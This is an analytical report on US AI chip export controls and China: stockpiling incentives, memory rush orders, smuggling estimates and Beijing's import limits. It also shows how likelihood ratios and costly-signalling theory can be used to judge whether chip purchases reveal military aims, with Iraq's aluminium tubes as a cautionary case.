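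The argument about civilian models is stronger than the one about direct purchases. The PLA can download DeepSeek-V3 and run it on sixteen H100s or on Chinese chips. It therefore benefits from the 2,048 H800s used to train the model, even though those chips never appear in a military procurement record. McFaul and Bresnick conclude from this that slowing China's civilian AI companies would also slow the PLA.

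That conclusion applies mainly to future models, because the PLA can keep using the open-weight models it already has, whatever happens to chip sales. It also depends on Chinese companies still needing American hardware, but McFaul and Bresnick note that one of them, Zhipu, is reportedly training models on Huawei's chips.

Military-civil fusion makes it hard to decide which chips to count. An analyst who counts only the machine that runs V3 for a PLA unit gets sixteen chips. Adding the cluster that trained the model gives

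16 + 2,048 = 2,064 chips.

An analyst who assumes that the PLA could use any civilian chip in China gets a figure of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. These figures are all arithmetically correct, but they measure different things, and only the first covers what the unit itself operates.

The largest figure is also misleading as a comparison with the United States, because the American military draws on civilian companies too, through Palantir's Maven, OpenAI's models at Los Alamos and Amazon's classified clouds. A comparison that counts China's civilian chips as military should count America's as well, and the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power on its territory as China.

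China's leaders may have more power than American leaders to direct private companies in a war, and the 1.5 million would matter more then. In peacetime, the procurement notices are evidence against treating all of China's chips as military, because a PLA laboratory that could take over any civilian computer would have little reason to advertise for sixteen H100s.

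## Do export controls slow stockpiling or speed it up?

US export controls speed up stockpiling before they take effect, because companies that expect a ban rush to buy, and slow it afterward, because companies can't get as many chips as they want. In China, the shortages have outlasted the stocks that companies built up in advance. Companies, not the Chinese government, placed the known rush orders. The government has at times kept out American chips that the US was willing to let companies sell.

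### How the rules changed

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) banned exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Nvidia responded with slower chips for the Chinese market. After BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, Nvidia designed the even weaker H20, which has less than a sixth of the processing power of an H200.

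Under both sets of rules, Chinese companies could still buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for their own chips. BIS restricted sales of advanced HBM on 2 December 2024, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains. The rule also covers South Korean makers Samsung and SK Hynix because they use American equipment.

In April 2025 BIS began requiring a licence for the H20, but Washington lifted the restriction in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States had to let Nvidia resume sales so that China would resume rare earth shipments, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

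On 8 December 2025, Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS reviews each application separately. China may receive at most half the volume shipped to American customers, and the seller must certify that the exports won't delay American orders. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips.

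Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, all listed as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). At the reported price of $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s, a tenth of the number of chips licensed.

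Chinese companies could generally still rent American chips abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also limits this by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. According to BIS (2026), the aim is to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on physical shipments.

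Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and so scores 16,000, which puts the threshold at

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s.

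Data centres that already provide more than this to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

Congress may tighten the rules again. In early December 2026 its leaders agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwells for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report on 8 December that Congress was on track to pass all three within days.

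### Why an expected ban brings buying forward

A company that will need a chip next year can buy it now or wait. Buying now costs money, because the chip loses value before the company needs it. Waiting is risky, because a ban may come first. Let *p* be the chance of a ban, *L* the loss from lacking the chip and *c* the cost of holding it. Buying early pays when

*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently when *p* > *c* ÷ *L*.

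For example, suppose a chip costs $12,000, about the price of an H20 in early 2025. If computation per dollar keeps doubling every 2.5 years, the chip loses about 24% of its value in a year, or $2,900. If interest, storage and insurance add $1,300, *c* is $4,200. If lacking the chip would cost the company $20,000 in lost business, then

$4,200 ÷ $20,000 = 21%.

The company should buy now if it thinks a ban within the year is more than 21% likely. These values are illustrative, and the threshold varies widely with the circumstances.

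| Situation | Holding cost | Loss without the chip | Buy early if the chance of a ban exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip needed in a year | $4,200 | $20,000 | 21% |
| Chip needed in three months | $1,050 | $20,000 | 5% |
| Chip needed in a year, smuggled chips at twice the price | $4,200 | $12,000 | 35% |
| Chip needed in a year, smuggled chips at 1.5 times the price | $4,200 | $6,000 | 70% |

The two smuggling rows assume that a company could always find a chip on the black market, so a ban would only raise the price it pays. Smuggling therefore weakens the reason to stockpile. A company with an empty data centre has the strongest reason to buy, because it can use the chips at once and has almost no holding cost.

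Early buying affects the timing of companies' purchases more than the total. If a company gets next year's chips now and no ban follows, it will need fewer next year. An observer who sees only the jump in orders could mistake it for a lasting build-up.

The amount of notice also matters. Once a government announces a ban that will take effect later, *p* is close to 1, and everyone who can still buy has a reason to do so. BIS gave much less notice in November 2026, when it filed the remote access rule three days before it took effect. Customers can't store rented computing time, so a Chinese company renting chips abroad can at most run its jobs sooner, before the February deadline.

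The AI Overwatch Act is also unlikely to lead Chinese companies to buy many chips legally before it passes, even though Congress has debated it openly. Washington has not allowed Blackwell sales to China, and Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s there, so these companies have few chips they could legally order.

### The rush for memory in 2024

The clearest example of early buying involved high-bandwidth memory (HBM). During the nine months when US officials were signalling that they would restrict HBM, Huawei and Baidu, a Chinese internet company, bought 6 million stacks from Samsung, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). BIS then announced the rule about a month before it took effect. In that month, Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly bought another 7 million Samsung HBM chips, probably worth more than $1 billion.

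Memory is especially worth buying early because it is a small part of a much more valuable product. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips uses eight stacks. At the reported value, those would have cost

8 × ($1 billion ÷ 7 million) ≈ $1,140.

Without them, Huawei can't finish a chip that may sell for many thousands of dollars. The possible loss was so much larger than the cost of holding them that even a small chance of a ban would have justified buying.

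The two rounds of purchases total 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI puts Chinese companies' stock of foreign memory at more than 10 million stacks, enough for roughly 1–2 million Ascend chips. The 7 million figure comes from press reports, and some of those stacks may have been ordered before BIS announced the rule.

Buying foreign memory early gave Huawei about two more years of supply. Huawei used much of it in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the rest to run out in 2026. Most of the stock is an older type that doesn't suit Huawei's Ascend 950DT, so Huawei is likely to put what remains into 910Cs.

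### The H20 orders in 2025

The Chinese technology companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent started preparing in 2024 for a possible ban on the H20. Nikkei Asia reported that they asked Nvidia to ship about one million of the chips, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. The orders were worth more than $12 billion, and Nvidia had delivered several billion dollars' worth before the licence requirement stopped shipments in April.

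The timing fits the early-buying model. A technology executive told Nikkei Asia that the industry had widely expected the restriction, and the companies wanted a year's supply of chips within a few months. But they also had reason to buy because demand for computing in China jumped after DeepSeek's models became popular early that year. Tencent began adding DeepSeek to WeChat, its messaging app, in February. The published figures don't show how many of the million chips the companies would have ordered anyway.

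The orders were also smaller in computing power than the number of chips suggests. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s between their launch in 2024 and the ban, equal to about 220,000 H100s. At $12,000 each, that is about 1.5 million chips, so an H20 counts as roughly 0.15 of an H100. The million H20s the companies wanted would have added about 150,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a tenth of what China had at the start of 2026.

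### What part did the Chinese state play?

Neither Nikkei Asia nor AI Frontiers reports that the Chinese government ordered or paid for these chips, and the buyers had good commercial reasons to order them. Unless the state has a right to use the chips, they are latent capacity rather than a government stockpile.

The state did have some influence. Beijing could have blocked the imports, as it later did with the H20, but it let them continue. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, which makes it easier for smugglers to find customers. Huawei's memory purchases supported Beijing's aim of building a domestic chip industry, so officials probably welcomed them. Officials may also have given companies private instructions, but the companies would probably have bought early anyway, so the rush is weak evidence of a government plan.

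### Evidence that the controls limit supply

China has about 10% of the AI compute produced since 2022, against America's 72%. That alone doesn't prove that the controls work, because American companies have also spent more. McGuire finds that US cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, though he thinks the Chinese companies invest less mainly because they can't get enough chips.

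China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell after the controls began. It was 20–25% before them, according to McGuire, and Nikkei Asia reports that it was nearly 17% in the year to January 2024 and 13% in the year after. Those figures depend on where Nvidia sent its bills. China's share could also have fallen even while sales there grew, because Nvidia's sales elsewhere were growing so quickly.

Production figures are stronger evidence. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Those chips would have as much computing power as about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output would equal 23 million. McGuire reached a similar result earlier, using different assumptions. He calculated that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026, it would produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. McGuire wants to keep the controls, but Epoch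 AI's separate estimate makes his result more credible.

The controls limit Huawei's output by restricting its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI expects half of the 1.5 million chips to use slower memory instead of HBM. About 430,000 would use what is left of the 2024 stock or memory smuggled in 2025, and another 80,000 would use other smuggled HBM. Only 240,000, or 16%, would use HBM made in China. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

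The amount of HBM that China can make is uncertain. AI Frontiers estimated in February 2026 that Chinese factories could supply enough for about 600,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI's figure is lower, partly because it covers only Huawei. That doesn't explain the whole difference, since Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets most of China's output. CXMT, China's main memory maker, bought manufacturing equipment early and probably has enough to keep expanding until 2026 or 2027, according to an analysis that AI Frontiers cites.

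Chinese AI developers have complained of shortages too. McGuire reports that DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete the run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

However, the shortage also gives Chinese companies a reason to make Huawei's chips work. According to SemiAnalysis, they have found ways to serve more users with the hardware they have. Epoch AI thinks their work on Ascend chips could improve Huawei's software and so attract more developers. Controls could therefore speed up the growth of China's own supply in the long run. But even under optimistic assumptions about memory, Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2030 output to be only 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output.

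### How many chips did smugglers bring in?

Smuggling has made the controls much less effective. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate covers only chips and servers that physically entered China, not rented computing power.

To reach this number, Epoch AI first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations said had gone missing or been diverted. The total was almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling. It guessed that investigators had found about a quarter of the total, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%.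 The median estimate was 530,000.

The other method started from China's black market. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers that journalists had found by the amount each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for chips that buyers arranged to import themselves. This gave a median of 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about activity that people try to hide. They may also share errors, because both rely on investigative reporting.

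By Epoch AI's figures, the alleged cases alone equal about a quarter of the computing power that China had imported legally or made itself. That implies a legal supply of around 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would then make up

660,000 ÷ (660,000 + 1,200,000) ≈ 35%

of China's total. The same calculation gives 19% at the low end of Epoch AI's range and 57% at the high end.

Controls also give smugglers more business. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled computing power rises from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because of the ban on the H20. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips while that ban was in force. But part of the increase came from smugglers switching to Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips, so computing power tripled while the number of chips grew by about two-thirds.

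Smuggling only partly replaces legal trade. Epoch AI notes that black-market buyers may pay 1.5 to 2 times the normal price. As with the rush orders, evidence that chips reached China doesn't show that its government bought them.

### Why Beijing has turned down American chips

After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 again in July 2025, Chinese regulators banned purchases of it and of the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. IFP reported that the stated reason was to promote Chinese alternatives. A government trying to collect as many chips as possible would have welcomed the H20.

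Protecting Huawei and other domestic chipmakers is a plausible motive. Their chips are weaker and their software less developed, so many companies would choose Nvidia if they could. IFP expects Beijing to create artificial demand for Chinese chips, for example by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure. A domestic supply would also be safer if relations with Washington worsened, as the sudden H20 ban in April 2025 showed.

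McGuire calls Beijing's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get permission to buy better chips, since Chinese companies badly needed any they could get. Trump did approve the much stronger H200 a few months later.

But Beijing then limited imports of the H200 as well. In early March 2026 Nvidia reportedly paused production while it waited for Chinese approval. In August, China let in a limited number for ByteDance and Tencent, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China. If Beijing had only been bargaining for the H200, it would have had little reason to restrict it once Washington agreed. Beijing more likely wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, though it could have been holding out for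 Blackwells.

These limits helped keep a large amount of computing power out of China. The 879,000 chips that BIS licensed would have provided about as much computing power as all the chips Huawei is likely to make in 2026. Beijing wasn't solely responsible for the shortfall, because American approvals took time and Nvidia later stopped shipping.

Import limits may also explain why about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. But at $27,000 each, they would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October. So either Nvidia had not yet sold most of them, or the reported number is too high.

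Beijing's choices suggest that it cares more about who makes its chips than about having as many as possible right away. It may still want a very large supply in the long run.

### Do sales to China take chips from American buyers?

Whether selling chips to China leaves fewer for American customers depends on whether Nvidia already has them in stock. IFP found only weak public evidence that selling existing H200s would have this effect. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025. Its recorded sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as buyers moved on to newer chips.

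The evidence is mixed. The typical rental price of an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00 during 2025, so people still wanted to use the chips. Some American companies might also have bought them at the $27,000 price Nvidia reportedly offered Chinese customers, since online prices were $30,000 or more. Only BIS could check this, because Nvidia negotiates its prices in private.

Making new H200s for China is harder to defend. They need the same kind of memory as Nvidia's B200, and an H200 uses six stacks while a B200 uses eight. IFP estimates that

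100,000 H200s × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000 B200s

is the number of B200s that making 100,000 H200s could delay. Since each B200 is more than twice as powerful, American customers would lose about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained.

This calculation assumes that memory makers can't produce any more HBM, however much customers offer to pay. IFP acknowledges that it therefore gives the largest possible loss. If the makers could supply half of the extra memory from new production, the number of B200s delayed would fall to 37,500. The assumption was fairly realistic for 2026, because all three big suppliers had sold out their capacity for the year. In March, Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity from H200s to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which suggests the two compete for the same factories.

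The sales in the quarter to October probably did little to limit supply for American buyers, because Nvidia's stock at the end of 2025 was several times larger than the 89,000 or so H200s that the $2.4 billion could have bought. But by IFP's method, the roughly 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made for China in early 2026 could have delayed as many as 187,500 B200s, whether or not the H200s ever reached China.

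The January 2026 rule was supposed to prevent such delays, but BIS may not have checked carefully. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

### How US licences shape allies' stocks

The January 2026 rule protects only customers who will use their chips in the United States. A South Korean ministry has no such protection, even though its Nvidia chips need memory from the same factories as H200s for China.

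Licences also affect who owns the chips in other countries. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because US officials fear that the chips could end up in China. Sales to companies with American headquarters are exempt, although the exporter must report them. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than the Malaysian government can buy chips. The rule may lead these countries to host American data centres even if they would have preferred a national stock.

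In the Gulf, the size and timing of American licences have largely determined how many chips state-backed companies could import. McGuire calculates that the 35,000 Nvidia chips approved for the UAE in 2025 had half as much processing power as all the AI chips Huawei produced in China that year. A country's stock of chips may therefore reflect its relations with Washington as much as its own plans.

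Frequent rule changes could also encourage governments outside China to buy early. BIS published its caps on exports to most of the world in January 2025, said in May that it would not enforce them, and formally withdrew most of the rule only in November 2026. A government that thinks new caps are likely has the same reason to order ahead as ByteDance did. A month after the caps were published, South Korea announced a plan to buy 10,000 GPUs, but this motive doesn't explain the plan because the caps exempted South Korea.

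## How far do chip purchases reveal military intentions?

A chip purchase is evidence of a military aim only if a government with that aim would be more likely to make it than a government without one. The number of chips announced is usually very weak evidence, because a country that wants a national language model and a country that wants to plan drone attacks might both order 10,000 GPUs. Details such as who is paying for the chips and where they will be installed are much stronger evidence of their purpose.

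Here, a purchase has a "military aim" if it is mainly for the armed forces or spy agencies. The definition is narrow because almost every government with an army wants some military AI. Chip purchases are weaker evidence of whether a state would ever use the machines to attack someone, since a hardened data centre is as useful to a defender as to an attacker.

### Putting numbers on the inference

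The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a sign supports the idea of a military aim:

likelihood ratio = chance of the sign with a military aim ÷ chance of the sign without one.

Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability, an observer multiplies the odds by this ratio. The odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the sign is worthless as evidence.

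Suppose an observer starts with a 30% estimate, or prior, that a purchase is mainly military. The odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. The observer then learns that the order is large and for general-purpose chips. If 55% of governments with a military aim would place such an order, and 50% of those without one, the ratio is 1.1:

0.43 × 1.1 ≈ 0.47, and 0.47 ÷ 1.47 ≈ 32%.

The large order raised the estimate by two percentage points. Suppose the chips are also going to a hardened site that security officials have accredited for secret work. If 40% of governments with a military aim would choose such a site, and only 4% of the others, the ratio is 10. The choice of site alone would raise the observer's estimate from 30% to 81%, and combining it with the large order would raise it to 82.5%.

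These values are illustrative. Measuring them would require a collection of past purchases whose purpose later became known, and no such collection exists for AI chips. The result also depends on the prior. An observer who started at 5% would reach only 37% on the same two facts, so analysts who agree about the evidence can still reach different conclusions about the government's intentions.

Multiplying the ratios works only if each sign adds new information. A defence ministry usually spends defence money, so an analyst who already knows that the buyer is a defence ministry learns little from the budget line. If each sign had a ratio of 10 and the analyst treated them as independent, a starting probability of 30% would rise to 98%. If the budget line had a ratio of only 1.2 once the buyer was known, the correct figure would be 84%.

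The absence of a sign is also evidence, though often weaker than its presence. In the example, 60% of governments with a military aim would not use a hardened site, compared with 96% of other governments. The ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.96, or about 0.63, so an observer who could establish that there was no such site should lower the estimated probability of a military aim from 30% to 21%.

### Which signs discriminate best

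The table ranks eight signs by how well they separate military purchases from civilian ones. The ratios are rough guesses, and the order is more reliable than the numbers.

| Sign | Version that suggests a military aim | Ratio | Why it isn't conclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Defence ministry, military unit or spy agency | 30 | Armies also run hospitals, schools and payrolls |
| Budget line | Defence or intelligence money | 15 | Defence budgets pay for some open science |
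| Site | Hardened and accredited for secret work | 10 | Police and diplomats also need secure buildings |
| Network | No connection to the public internet | 5 | Tax and health agencies isolate some systems |
| Software specified | Tools for a task such as cracking passwords | 4 | Police and security companies use many of the same tools |
| Permitted users | Armed forces on the list | 3 | A shared government machine may admit every ministry |
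| Chip type | Fast 64-bit arithmetic | 1.5 | Climate and materials scientists need it too |
| Quantity | Tens of thousands of chips | 1.1 | Companies and laboratories also place large orders |

How much a software purchase reveals about military intentions depends on what the software does. A tender for a program that trains neural networks reveals almost nothing, but there is no plausible civilian explanation for buying a system that assigns targets to a group of drones.

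Quantity ranks last because most military uses need between a few chips and a few thousand. An order for 50,000 might even be slightly more typical of an industrial programme, in which case its ratio would be below 1. Quantity is more useful for ruling out possibilities. For example, a state with 2,000 chips will not soon train a frontier model for military or other use.

### Three purchases under the same test

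South Korea's National AI Computing Center probably isn't mainly for military use. A government that mainly wanted to equip its armed forces would be unlikely to hand the centre to a company led by Samsung SDS and open it to businesses and universities. If the owner and intended users together have a likelihood ratio of 0.2, and the 15,000 chips have a ratio of 1.1, the estimated probability of a mainly military purpose falls from 30% to about 9%. The centre is good evidence of an industrial policy, but South Korea's armed forces may still get computing power elsewhere, since the defence ministry is planning its own data centre.

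The Pentagon's AI Arsenal is for military use, since the Pentagon is the buyer, but the purchase reveals less about what kind of military use. The Pentagon would ask for modern GPUs in secure buildings whether it wanted to catch up with American companies or overtake China. The budget line is also imprecise, because DefenseScoop reports that the requested money would also let the Pentagon set up a National Security Investment Fund to address weaknesses in manufacturing, energy, communications and logistics. Congress hasn't funded the request, so it is evidence of what the administration wanted, not of what the armed forces will have.

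McFaul and Bresnick found a Chinese military tender for sixteen H100s. The order is tiny, but its purpose is the clearest of the three examples because the tender lists the task and the software as well as the laboratory seeking the chips. An observer can be nearly certain that this laboratory wanted American chips for military research in May 2025, but can't infer anything from the tender about the rest of the Chinese military.

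### Is buying chips a costly signal?

Besides leaving clues they may not have meant to give, governments deliberately try to show their intentions, but they have trouble being believed. Any government can easily promise that a data centre is for peaceful use, so one planning a war would make the same promise. Political scientists call a message costly if an insincere sender would lose too much by copying it.

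Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for leaders to signal their intentions. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands, for instance by making a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of tied hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who used game theory in the 1950s to explain how the United States could make its promises to defend distant places believable.

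In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek noticed that Fearon's two types of costly signal differ in whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does next. Combining these distinctions gives four types. CSET applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

| Type | When the sender pays | Does later behaviour change the cost? | CSET's example from AI |
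|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in facilities for testing AI |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | Public commitments to test models |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Accounting tools for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes | Investment in models that people can interpret |

A chip purchase looks like a sunk cost, because the government pays a large sum up front. But civilian users can repay much of it. Let *K* be the price of the chips, *V* their value to civilian users, and *M* the extra value they have for a government with a military aim. A government without that aim buys if *V* is greater than *K*. A government with it buys if *V* + *M* is greater than *K*. The purchase therefore separates the two only when

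*V* < *K* < *V* + *M*.

A chip purchase is evidence of a military aim only if the expected civilian benefits don't justify the price. For example, a government might be considering a $1.5 billion order, roughly what South Korea spent in 2026. If it expects $2 billion of benefit to science and industry, it will buy whether or not it has a military aim, so the purchase doesn't reveal whether it has one. If it expects only $500 million of civilian benefit, but the chips would be worth another $1.5 billion to its armed forces, only a government with a military aim should buy. In practice the civilian value is often high, because almost any university or company can use a GPU. Governments also overestimate demand or pay for prestige, so even a purchase that makes no commercial sense isn't proof of a military aim.

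The same inequality explains why the site ranks so high in the table. Thick walls, shielding against eavesdropping and staff with security clearances increase *K* but add little to *V*, so few governments would pay for them just to help startups train chatbots.

Buying chips doesn't tie a government's hands either. A government that buys 10,000 GPUs and never uses them in a war faces no penalty and can lend them to universities. By contrast, Slantchev argues that military actions such as mobilisation both sink costs and tie hands. Quek explains that they tie hands partly by raising the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive than backing down. Chips could raise that chance only if the armed forces already had the software, data and trained staff to use them.

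Reducible costs are the closest fit for chip purchases, since the buyer pays now and may get the money back later. In December 2017, Quek tested all four types of cost on 1,707 American adults. They read about an imaginary Country X that threatened war over territory, and about what the threat had cost X or would cost it, rated as 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. Reducible costs made the threat more believable even when they were low, while the other three types did so only when they were high.

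That result doesn't carry over to ordinary chip purchases, because chips are also useful to a government in peacetime. In the experiment, X got its money back only by carrying out the threat. Quek's real-world example, bomb shelters for civilians, is closer to a hardened data centre, which is most valuable in a war. The participants were also members of the public judging an abstract threat, rather than intelligence analysts judging a budget.

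A government might instead want to show that its chips are not for military use. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine a more extreme version of this, in which the United States tries to assure its rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They conclude that sunk costs work badly for this, because a state with aggressive plans has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a pre-emptive attack, so it would willingly make the same sacrifice to look harmless. Opening a national computing centre to universities has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because a government with a hidden military aim would give up little by doing so and could take the machines back later.

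CSET adds that some signals are unintentional, and that companies may think about their costs differently from governments. Most chip purchases are probably not messages to a rival. Observers should judge them as they would any other trace of an activity, by the likelihood ratio, meaning how much more likely the purchase would be if the state had military aims than if it did not.

### Should rivals ignore intentions and judge capacity?

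Sorting chip purchases by their apparent purpose may not matter if a state can quickly turn civilian compute to military use, because its rivals should then prepare for what it could do, whatever it seems to want. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, argues that foundation models, which are large models that can do many tasks, make civilian AI easy to repurpose, which makes it hard for states to discern one another's intentions. For example, a model that summarises court documents can also summarise intercepted messages on the same chips. Los Alamos made a similar switch when it moved its Venado supercomputer from open science to secret work.

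A government's intentions can also change faster than its data centres. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem. New leaders may want different things, and power may change what existing leaders want. An observer could correctly judge a government to be peaceful in 2026 and find it hostile in 2029, with the same machines. Some military analysts already seem to focus on capacity rather than intentions. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind, whose program beat the best human players at the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

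For planning purposes this argument is right. Suppose a neighbouring state would lose $50 billion if it were unprepared for a rival's military use of AI, and preparing would cost $2 billion. It should prepare if it thinks such use is more than 4% likely, since

$2 billion ÷ $50 billion = 4%.

The 9% estimate for South Korea's centre would pass that threshold, even though it means that military use is unlikely. But the neighbour still needs a probability to do the calculation. A larger stock of chips mostly raises the loss the neighbour might suffer, and does much less to raise the chance that the other government has decided to inflict one. Latent capacity is therefore a reason to plan for possible military use, but not evidence that a government has decided on it. An analyst who equated the two would have to treat every rich country with a large cloud industry as a threat, and rank those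 countries by the size of the industry.

Converting civilian compute to military use can also take longer than the argument assumes. American spy agencies, for example, lacked suitable buildings for chips that ordinary businesses were already using. A government at war might waive many of its peacetime rules, but it would still need to connect the machines to military data and find people to run them.

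Some of those steps are visible, such as security accreditation for a commercial site, a dedicated line to a defence network, and job advertisements for engineers with clearances. A rival worried about latent capacity would learn more by watching for these steps than by counting chips again.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

American intelligence agencies misjudged a dual-use purchase before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, eventually tens of thousands of them. The CIA thought the tubes were for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the form needed for a bomb. The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

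Most agencies sided with the CIA. In October 2002 their joint National Intelligence Estimate cited the tubes as "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that the programme had ended in 1991 and that the tubes were most likely meant for rockets.

A presidential commission found in *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of its report, that analysts had concentrated on whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge. Every agency agreed that they could, but that was the wrong test, because the tubes were made of the same material and had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. If a rocket programme would order those dimensions 95% of the time and a centrifuge programme 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio for centrifuges is about 0.05, and a 30% prior probability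 that the tubes were for centrifuges falls to about 2%.

Analysts also misread the tubes' price and tight manufacturing tolerances. The estimate treated Iraq's price of up to $17.50 a tube as suspiciously high, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for tubes made to looser specifications. Analysts thought the tolerances pointed to centrifuges, but the Energy Department replied that inexperienced engineers often demand more precision than they need when they copy someone else's design.

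The size of Iraq's tube order was, if anything, evidence against a bomb program. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this poor design to make one nuclear weapon a year. It was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, more than any country secretly developing a bomb had ever run.

The worst error was a logical one that some analysts made when Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. They called this a cover story and took it as further support for their view. But Iraq would have said the same thing whether lying or telling the truth, so the statement should barely have changed anyone's estimate. If finding a sign raises a probability, failing to find it has to lower the probability, as in the example of the hardened site, where the estimate rises to 81% or falls to 21%. The commission found that analysts had instead built a theory that almost nothing could disprove.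 In September 2002 the CIA even turned down a suggestion to get the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, because it had already reached its conclusion.

Other inquiries agreed about the tubes. A US Senate committee concluded that the information available before the war pointed to rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The Independent reported that Britain's Butler Review found the evidence for rockets overwhelming, but also found that British intelligence had been right to consider the nuclear possibility carefully. This fits the likelihood method, in which an analyst can take a frightening possibility seriously and still judge it less likely in light of the evidence.

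The commission concluded that so many analysts went wrong because of poor technique, and it found no political pressure. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the same agencies, with the same managers and methods, had produced more cautious and more accurate estimates from 1998 to 2001. The discovery of the tubes in 2001 could explain part of the change. But an Energy Department analyst told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme, though the analyst also denied any political pressure. Writing down likelihood ratios won't help if analysts choose the numbers to suit a conclusion they already want.

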